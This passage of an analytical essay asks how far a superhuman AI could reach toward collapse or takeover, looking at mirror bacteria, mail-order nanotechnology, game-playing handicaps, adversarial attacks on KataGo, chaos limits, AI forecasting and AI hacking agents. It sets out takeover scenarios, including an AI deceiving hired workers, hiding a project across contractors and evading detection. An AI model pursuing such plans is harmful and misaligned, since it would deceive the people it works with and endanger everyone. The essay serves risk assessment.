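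Most of these proposals would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that enzymes break these molecules down slowly, so medicines made from them can last longer in the body. More than 20 approved medicines, including one for dialysis patients, contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Scientists have not agreed on the point at which research towards a living mirror organism should stop.

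The time available for agreement may be shrinking. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times stresses that it is neither mirror life nor alive in the usual sense. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that an AI more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

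### A weakness created by history

Physics treats left-handed and right-handed molecules almost exactly alike. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because its molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of everything that had evolved before it. If life had started with the opposite handedness, mirror bacteria would live harmlessly in our guts, and it would be dangerous to create the gut bacteria we have today.

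Nielsen once thought that the existence of recipes for ruin depended only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology. Mirror bacteria fit his later view that accidents of history, such as existing immunity, matter too. Smallpox, for instance, had long circulated in Spain when it reached Mexico, where people had no immunity to it. The world can therefore become more or less exploitable without any change in the laws of physics.

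To find weaknesses of this kind, an agent would need to know which molecules life happens to use, how immune cells respond to them and what eats bacteria in soil. Physics alone would not be enough, but humans have already published much of this knowledge. The warning drew mostly on existing experiments and established biology. Earlier writers had raised the danger, but nobody had carefully combined immunology, ecology and synthetic biology to analyse it thoroughly. A mind well read in all three fields could have done so sooner.

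### Why the scientists stopped

In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two researchers who had worked towards mirror cells say they were excited about the field until they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be in the wild. They stepped back from research that they saw could lead to catastrophe, as we would expect if human motives protect civilisation.

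Giving up mirror bacteria was fairly easy, however. The signatories saw little practical benefit in them, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. No enemy seemed close to building them first, whereas fear of a German bomb had kept many physicists working on the Manhattan Project. Restraint also depends on people believing the warning, and RAND expects that some might still pursue mirror life because they reject the evidence, trust their own precautions or imagine they could control it as a weapon.

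Publishing the warning carried a risk too. Nielsen thinks merely naming a dangerous technology can sometimes help bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to start what became the leading AI companies. But the group could hardly have persuaded other scientists to stop without explaining why. Szilard faces the same difficulty in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story.

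### An agent with no reason to stop

An agent that did not care about living things could have done the same analysis and kept the result secret. It could have done the analysis without a laboratory, but it would have needed one to make the bacteria. The signatories estimated that, as of 2024, this would take another 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars, far more than most small groups could raise. An AI working in secret would have to keep skilled people on the project for years, either with their consent or by deceiving them about its purpose, and other scientists now know what to look for. How much time a more capable mind could save depends on how many of the experiments it could replace with reasoning.

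The agent would also need a reason to release mirror bacteria despite the consequences. Nobody could contain them once they had spread, so releasing them would suit only an AI that no longer needed people or did not value its own future.

Nielsen considers mirror bacteria a plausible candidate for a recipe for ruin, but they are currently neither cheap nor easy to make. Once someone succeeds, others might copy the method at much lower cost and leave out any safeguards. The signatories therefore oppose creating even a supposedly safe mirror bacterium.

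## Molecular machines: whether thinking can replace experiment

A mind confined to a computer might work out how to make something as dangerous as a mirror bacterium, but somebody would still have to produce it in a laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known scenario in which an AI gets around this. His AI designs microscopic machines by thought alone and has people build the first ones by mail order, without telling them what they are making. The scenario is mainly a test of reach, because it depends on whether a mind could replace years of experiments with better reasoning.

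### The mail-order scenario

Yudkowsky's usual version is in a list of reasons to fear advanced AI, which he first posted in June 2022 and which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, has republished. In this scenario, an AI with internet access orders proteins from companies that make them to customers' designs. It then pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix them. The mixture assembles itself into a tiny factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

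Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. It ends in extinction, but machines that could do even part of it could cause collapse. However, the "sufficiently powerful intelligence" he describes may be far more capable than the modestly superhuman mind in the claim.

### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they point out that self-copying microscopic factories already exist, such as algae, which run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, and these can make almost any protein if given the right instructions.

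Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers could do much better than evolution, which has to work in small steps. If five genes are useful only in combination, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think evolution relies on proteins because chance mutations can more easily improve a loosely held molecule, whereas a designer could use stronger materials.

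Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit in a speck of dust. Computer memory has since come fairly close to that density, but this took a worldwide industry more than sixty years. The precedent supports their view of what is possible, but it gives less support to their expectation that AI will make such advances much faster.

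### Drexler and Smalley

The idea of factories that build things molecule by molecule comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler. Between 2001 and 2003, he argued about it in print with Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

Smalley objected that a machine could not pick up and place atoms one at a time. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit where the reaction takes place, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes already bring molecules together precisely without them.

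*Grey goo is unlikely*, a 2023 forum post on the chemistry of such machines, quotes Smalley's conclusion that controlling a reaction would take “something very much like an enzyme”. But enzymes mostly work in water, and he doubted that they could make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would position reactive molecules mechanically, without water. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* adds that Smalley feared nanotechnology would lose its public support because of talk of apocalyptic self-copying machines.

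Both men accepted that molecular machines made of protein are possible, since cells are full of them. They disagreed about whether anyone could go from there to dry machines made of much harder materials, a step Yudkowsky's scenario requires. Jacob Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, reviewed Drexler's main technical book in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. He found that the mathematics worked well enough to be interesting but that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments.

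### Ten months of work on diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the forum author titotal, a computational physicist, examines how scientists tried to build such machines through the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that began in the early 2000s. Its members wanted to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place, then automate the process, run it many times in parallel and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three steps by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

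Nearly all of the work was theoretical. In one typical paper, researchers simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool can't rely on friction as a hand does when it holds a brick, so it has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away, which may pull the brick off too. In the simulation, the better of two designs failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. Two such tools would also fuse if their tips met. According to a later paper, the better tool worked every time, but titotal finds this hard to believe.

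Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had criticised Drexler's proposals. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the surface they needed, so they could not have told whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended by the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

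From this, titotal guesses that self-copying factories of Drexler's kind are at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they are possible at all, and notes that supporters, including Yudkowsky in 1999, have made far too optimistic forecasts. But a small, underfunded project is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded one could do, and weaker still about what a superhuman mind could do. The project is more useful for showing what kind of obstacle stopped it. The theorists had calculated how to place the atoms, but the experiment failed because nobody could see the surface well enough.

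### Does it matter if this design fails?

Readers of the review argued about what it means for the wider danger. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps saying the ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and who, when an engineer shows the boilers are sound, says it will hit a sandbar instead. This reader thought the passenger may still be right, but listeners should worry a little less. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were just one example of what a saboteur could do.

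How much less worried they should be depends on how much their case relied on the example. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence could find a fast way to destroy us with new technology and, if such a way exists, a 40 per cent chance that diamond machines would work. Learning that diamond machines cannot work should lower their first estimate to 37.5 per cent. If they had given diamond machines only a 5 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 49 per cent.

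Several readers said that specially designed bacteria would be enough. These would avoid the problems of diamond, and titotal considers DNA-based nanotechnology the most promising kind. Some sceptics reply that any such organism would have to use the same materials and energy sources as ordinary bacteria, which other living things have had billions of years to evolve defences against. They add that people can kill tigers because they can forge iron weapons, while a microbe cannot make tools outside its own body. However, invasive microbes sometimes spread where local species have poor defences, and evolution cannot reach every possible design, including mirror bacteria if the warning about them is correct.

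### Learning more from the same data

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that an AI would need many experiments, arguing that people learn far less from their data than they could. He illustrated this in 2008 with a story about a world of human geniuses who receive a message from another universe through flickering stars, at about one bit per second. With very little data and decades of thought, they work out much of the physics of the senders' world. The senders turn out to be slow and not very clever. The humans talk them into granting internet access, order the local equivalent of proteins by mail and build molecular machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans, which is three days for the senders.

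The humans in the story stand for an AI and the senders for us. Half a billion years pass for the humans in three days of the senders' time, so they think about 60 billion times faster. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people on existing hardware. At that speed, three days would allow 82 years of thought, compared with one month at ten times human speed.

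The story is right that scientists rarely use data perfectly. A yes-or-no observation can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so even a perfect reasoner needs about 30 observations to pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones. A reasoner who rules out only a quarter each time needs about 72. Better reasoning can therefore cut the number of observations by more than half in this case, but it can't reduce it below about 30. Even a perfect reasoner can't rule out any hypotheses using an irrelevant observation.

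An AI might also replace experiments with simulations. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary molecules, but they can solve the equations exactly only for the simplest cases. Researchers have to approximate the rest, and titotal writes that good simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. One reader replied that a patient AI could easily wait that long. A harder problem is that nobody can check whether an approximation is good enough for a new kind of molecule without making the molecule. In some larger systems, small errors also grow so quickly that even a nearly perfect model soon fails.

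### “Thinkism”

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, quoted an early version of the mail-order scenario in *Thinkism* (2008). In that version, the AI works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours and receives its order by courier two days later. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems “thinkism”.

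Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and an AI cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He still expects an AI to speed up science, perhaps greatly, but not to make discoveries in a day.

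Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an intelligent mind would look for ways around slow tests. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because tests are cheap, whereas probe designers think much harder before launch because failure is expensive. But probe designers also rely on well-understood physics and lessons from many earlier failures. The first six spacecraft in NASA's Ranger programme, which was meant to photograph the Moon up close, failed.

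The mail-order scenario works only if the first attempt, or one of the first few, succeeds. Suppose a design has 20 new parts, all of which must work. If each part independently has a 90 per cent chance of working without being tested first, the whole design has a 12 per cent chance. If each part has a 99 per cent chance, the whole design has an 82 per cent chance. A better mind could therefore make a first attempt much more likely to succeed, but only if its knowledge of each part is already very reliable.

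Kelly's argument matters most when waiting takes up a large share of a project. A ten-year project might involve five years of thinking and five of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks ten times faster would finish in five and a half years, and an infinitely fast one would still need five. If the ten-times-faster mind also chose its experiments well enough to need only a quarter as many, it would finish in 21 months.

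In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds a similar limit in AI research. He models AI systems that design their own successors. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, abilities can grow extremely fast but cannot become infinite by a particular date, however large each improvement is. Laboratory work also proceeds in rounds, and many of them involve waiting for something to grow, react or arrive.

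### How computers learned to predict proteins

The history of protein research partly supports both Kelly and Yudkowsky. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. For decades, scientists had to measure these shapes in the laboratory, which could take months or years for a single protein. Critics of the mail-order scenario used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without planet-sized computers.

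In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022, the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Yudkowsky remarks in his list that people have raised the old objection less often since AlphaFold 2, and he is right that those who raised it greatly overestimated the computing power needed.

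But AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes from experimental data, not from the laws of physics alone. It was trained on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971, and on the sequences of many more proteins. Kelly was right that experiments had to come first. But once they had produced enough data, a computer could do in minutes what had taken a laboratory years. The scientific literature may contain other answers that nobody has extracted yet, and a superhuman mind might find them without new experiments.

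Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than inventing a useful one. In 2003, the biochemist David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. By 2025, researchers designing a protein to stick to a chosen target still had to make and test candidates, but a few dozen were often enough to find one that worked, where they had once screened thousands or more. A molecular factory that builds other machines would need many such parts to work together in the right order. Apart from living cells, a program would have no comparable archive of working molecular factories to learn from.

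Better reasoning can speed up designing molecules, choosing experiments and finding errors, sometimes by a very large factor. It cannot supply measurements that nobody has made, or make cells grow and chemicals react as fast as a mind can think. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a more useful way to argue about such limits, which is to choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and estimate how long the work would take. For molecular machines, most of the disagreement would probably be about how many rounds of testing they need.

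### Borrowed hands

Until an AI has its own machines, it needs people to do its physical work. In *Contra EY*, Nikita Sokolsky writes that it would depend on “imperfect human hands” for a very long time. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of people but lacked tacit knowledge. If an AI could teach such knowledge through a screen, it could choose from far more people to do the work.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The 153 participants were given a series of biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people against five, so chance could easily explain the difference.

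Success at individual tasks gives a little more information. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely or much more likely. This uncertainty grows over successive tasks. If the same effect applied to three hard tasks in a row, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by between 0.4 and 18.

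The trial is reasonable evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It does not show whether later models would do so, or how much any model helps people who already have the skills. The novices in the trial also decided what to ask and when, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would plan the work itself and could hire an experienced person for each part.

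Contractors could do much of the laboratory work when it is routine. Companies already make proteins and run standard tests for customers they never meet, and some laboratories let customers order experiments that robots carry out. An AI with money could use these services without training anyone. They would be much less help with machines that nobody has ever built. Such work needs new equipment and people who can find out why an experiment failed, and even Moriarty's skilled team could not see the diamond surface.

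Robots could eventually take over more of this work, but titotal points out that building a large automated laboratory would itself be a huge project, and that the AI could not use molecular machines to build it. A long project would also require an AI that pursues its goal by whatever route works. Grace thinks many useful systems might not behave like this. They could plan a company's business cleverly without ever considering inventing nanotechnology to help it.

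Every extra round of testing means more orders, more payments and more people who might ask what the work is for. An AI could split the work among many contractors so that none saw the whole project, but it would then have to coordinate them and find out which had made a mistake. For this reason, titotal thinks we would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if we look for it.

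## Games and forecasts: what greater skill buys

Playing a board game requires only thinking, without the wait for experiments that designing molecular machines would involve. Games also have exact results, so they provide some of the best measurements of the advantage greater skill gives. They are mainly evidence about reach, because extra skill limits what a mind modestly above human level can do.

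### Room above the best players

Grace points out that AI can far surpass people only at tasks where people fall far short of the best possible performance. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and no designer could make a fork twice as good as the ones we have. At Go, people turned out to be far from the best possible play, even after studying the game for more than two thousand years.

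In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee (Mind Matters, 2021). Nielsen quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that another version had shown that “not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go”.

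Chess players and programs are both rated on the Elo scale, and their ratings rise or fall with their results. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a strong club player at about 1,800. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best programs are above 3,600. The weaker player's expected share of the points in a match is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap between the two ratings. For Carlsen against a program rated 3,600, that is about 1.6 points in 100 games. The figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

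The gap between Carlsen and the club player is larger than the gap between the program and Carlsen. A lead no bigger than those between humans is therefore enough to win almost every time, which supports the idea that a modest advantage in skill can be decisive.

But games are “a very, very unusual thing”, according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters. The article notes that in chess and Go both players can see every piece. Outside games, the rewards for intelligence look much smaller. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but gives them no power over everyone else.

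### Playing with a handicap

Players in an even game start with equal resources, but an AI that turned against humanity would start with far fewer than humans would. Handicap games are a closer comparison. In handicap Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player.

In January 2018, Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone head start. Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019. He won the first with a two-stone head start, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again. Go players now usually put the gap between top professionals and the best programs at two or three stones. That is a small head start on a board with 361 points, but it offsets an advantage that leaves the professional almost no chance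 in an even game.

In chess, a stronger player can take a handicap by starting without a piece. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when Komodo started each game without a knight. By the usual count, a knight is worth 3 of each side's 39 points of material, or less than a tenth.

Later programs did better, and by 2025 versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap play were beating grandmasters in fast games while a knight down. An ordinary chess program chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it rates a position as nearly lost when it is a knight down. A program trained for handicaps instead chooses moves that lead to complicated positions in which people make mistakes. Fast games also help it, because people have less time to check their moves. The size of the handicap a stronger player can overcome therefore depends on how well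 it knows its opponent's weaknesses and how quickly both sides must act.

A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a forum post about the limits of intelligence, argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average person with enough extra stones. The reader concludes that people can control an AI by limiting its information and equipment. Another reader agrees about Go but replies that people are giving AI systems as many resources as they can.

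Nobody knows how to convert a handicap of stones or knights into money, laboratories or armies. But the results show that greater skill and greater resources can offset each other, and that it can take a surprisingly large advantage in skill to make up for a disadvantage in resources. Humanity's initial advantage in resources over a single AI system is far larger than a knight, but the AI would not have to fight all of humanity at once if most people did not know that a contest had begun.

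### A trap for superhuman Go programs

A program can also be far stronger than any human and still lose to a simple trick. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its training used a fraction of the computing that KataGo's had.

Their first attacker, in 2022, exploited the scoring rules that computers use by getting KataGo to end the game before securing its territory. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality, because people would have scored the same positions as wins for KataGo.

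The attacker reported in 2023 won real games by letting KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The same method worked against other leading programs, though less reliably.

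In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: adding examples of the trap to KataGo's training, as its developers had done; repeated rounds of attack and retraining; and training a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three most of the time, usually with another variation on the ring. As of that study, nobody had found a reliable repair, even though researchers knew what kind of mistake to look for.

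A superhuman AI may have blind spots that ordinary people can exploit, so people might still be able to stop an AI that would beat them in a straight contest. But Wang and colleagues found the trap by playing KataGo repeatedly. People would need similar access to a hostile AI before they had to stop it, and an AI that had copied itself elsewhere might have changed since they last tested it.

The result is worrying for defenders too, because human institutions also perform well on average but fail in particular situations. KataGo played millions of games against itself without learning to recognise the danger, because its opponents had the same weakness. A government that practises against people who think like its own staff could miss a weakness for the same reason. An attacker cannot practise against a government millions of times, but it can study a long public record of frauds, wars and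 failed emergency plans.

### The limits of prediction

Go players know exactly what each move will do to the board. Outside games, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions, and in some systems even perfect reasoning cannot do this far in advance. A system is chaotic if small errors in what we know about it grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every *τ* days, that a forecaster starts with an error of *δ*, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *Δ*. The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster can usefully see, is then:

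*T* = *τ* × log₂(*Δ*/*δ*)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely adds about 6.6 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20. Adding a year would take about 10^55 times more precision. In the real atmosphere, small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones, so better measurement extends the horizon even less.

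Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They imagine a mind with unlimited computing power but bound by the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics would still prevent it from measuring anything perfectly, and chaos can magnify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects things we can see. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. A better mind could extend that limit a little, but not to a year.

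Heninger and Johnson do not claim that chaos makes everything unpredictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but we can be confident that July will be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems, even the averages shift unpredictably.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* also suggests that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. But one commenter on the paper's forum version pointed out that ordinary manipulators do well without such predictions. Another thought that if an AI had to keep intervening to maintain its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break it.

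The claim about collapse depends largely on what an attacker would need to know in advance. An agent that released a self-spreading organism would need to know roughly how fast it spread and whether people could stop it, but not where each copy went. The spread might be fairly predictable on average, but the decisions of a few frightened governments would be much harder to predict.

### Would a better mind make better long-term plans?

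The computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied similar reasoning to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI systems will surpass people in fields such as programming, hacking and parts of science. But they doubt that better thinking would help nearly as much with plans that take years and depend on many other people, because the world becomes too unpredictable for elaborate strategies to work.

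Barak and Edelman ask readers to imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by an AI. The AI executive might recommend the equivalent of sacrificing a queen in chess, with no explanation except a vast tree of possible moves and replies. They think such strategies would rarely work outside games, so the human executive would not be at a great disadvantage.

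A hostile AI would therefore face people equipped with powerful AI tools, who would be much harder to defeat than unaided humans. Barak and Edelman suggest, for instance, that such tools could help people write software with mathematical proof that it is secure. Their case against an AI takeover depends on the claim that systems with short-term goals will also be powerful in key fields. If these are nearly as useful as systems with long-term goals, people can rely on them and keep strategy for themselves.

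Barak and Edelman argue that quick thinking is not the key to leadership, citing data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick thinking were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

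This is weak evidence about superhuman minds. The tests compared people within the ordinary human range, and companies choose leaders partly for their connections, confidence and willingness to do the job. It does suggest that leaders need more than cleverness.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long plans are difficult to learn. If each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 36 per cent of 20-step attempts avoid every dead end, but only 0.6 per cent of 100-step attempts do. An AI rewarded only for complete success would therefore have very little to learn from on the longer task. AlphaGo's successors could return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible when running a company or fighting a war.

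The history of chess is a reason for caution about relying on people with tools. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything. They would reply that chess is the sort of closed, predictable problem at which we should expect machines to excel.

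One reader of their essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people cannot match, so showing that most fail is not enough. Another pointed out that science and engineering also take long-term planning. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, laid out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it.

Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger against a takeover, which would take years of planning, than against collapse. Causing collapse might take an AI only a few months of hacking or technical research, which are among the fields where they expect AI to do best. Short, destructive plans therefore remain a danger even if they are right about long-term strategy.

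### Acting without knowing the future

The pinball post calculates that nobody could predict a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces, even with measurements accurate to the width of an atom. Yet expert players can keep a ball in play for a very long time by catching it with the flippers, aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them, and keeping it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

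A reader who criticised the post at length argued that prediction and control can substitute for each other. An agent that reacts quickly needs less foresight. Fast control systems, for example, hold the unstable hot gas inside an experimental fusion reactor without predicting its behaviour far ahead. The reader also listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as guiding the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine or paying an expert to play. An attacker looks for actions that work in most futures and corrects its mistakes as it goes. Cortés did this when he lost Tenochtitlan and came back with a larger army and a fleet.

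Being able to correct failures can improve a plan's chances more than better foresight. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has an 11 per cent chance of success. Better foresight that raised each step's chance to 90 per cent would raise the plan's chance to 35 per cent. An agent with no better foresight that could retry each failed step once would have a 66 per cent chance.

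But failures may also alert defenders. If half of all failures exposed the plan and ended it, the chance of success with retries would fall from 66 per cent to 28 per cent. Correcting mistakes helps most where an attacker can fail unnoticed, so the reply is weaker where defenders are watching closely.

Defenders can correct their mistakes too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that steering a chaotic system takes continued intervention, and that people who respond faster than an intruder can cancel the intruder's influence even if they are much less intelligent. Governments rarely respond faster than software, but they could use software of their own. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before.

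### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting competitions directly test whether more skill brings more foresight, and among people it brings a good deal. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records. They predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Human affairs therefore stay somewhat predictable for longer than the weather does.

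AI systems have improved rapidly at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only about four months.

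Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also tests AI forecasters against a team of ten experienced people it calls Pros. A score of zero would mean that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros were ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the AI team:

| Season | AI team's score | Clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
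| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is small and could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros still finished above every AI. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

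A second test gave a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in this, but a comparison with forecasts people make today would be more convincing.

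Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were weaker still, because researchers tested the systems on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these results, since information about the outcome can leak into what a system reads. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem by using questions about future events.

Matching the best human forecasters is a much smaller achievement than AlphaGo Zero's in Go. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes the machines' advantage mostly to speed and thoroughness, and describes their judgement as generally worse than ours. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, would need a week to do research that a system can do in half an hour. For one question, the system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

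It is unclear how much anyone could improve on the best forecasters. On ForecastBench, some questions come with the price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, by 11 August 2026, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. The prices may already reflect most of what anyone can know, or the forecasters may not yet be good enough to beat them.

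Some market prices seem to leave room for improvement. A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many people trading, a few will do extraordinarily well by luck.

Forecasters in these contests mostly predict what will happen, whereas an agent choosing a plan needs to know what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author consulted in late 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. An AI planning an attack would therefore be weakest at predicting how people would respond, unless it could watch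 their response and adjust.

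## AI agents and software in 2026: how much of the digital world can be broken into

An AI that attacks software can see how its target responds and adjust within seconds. Everything it has to reach is on a network, so it doesn't need a laboratory or people to do physical work for it. We can therefore test all four premises against existing systems. By 2026, AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had found previously unknown security flaws and broken into companies that no human had told them to attack.

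### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

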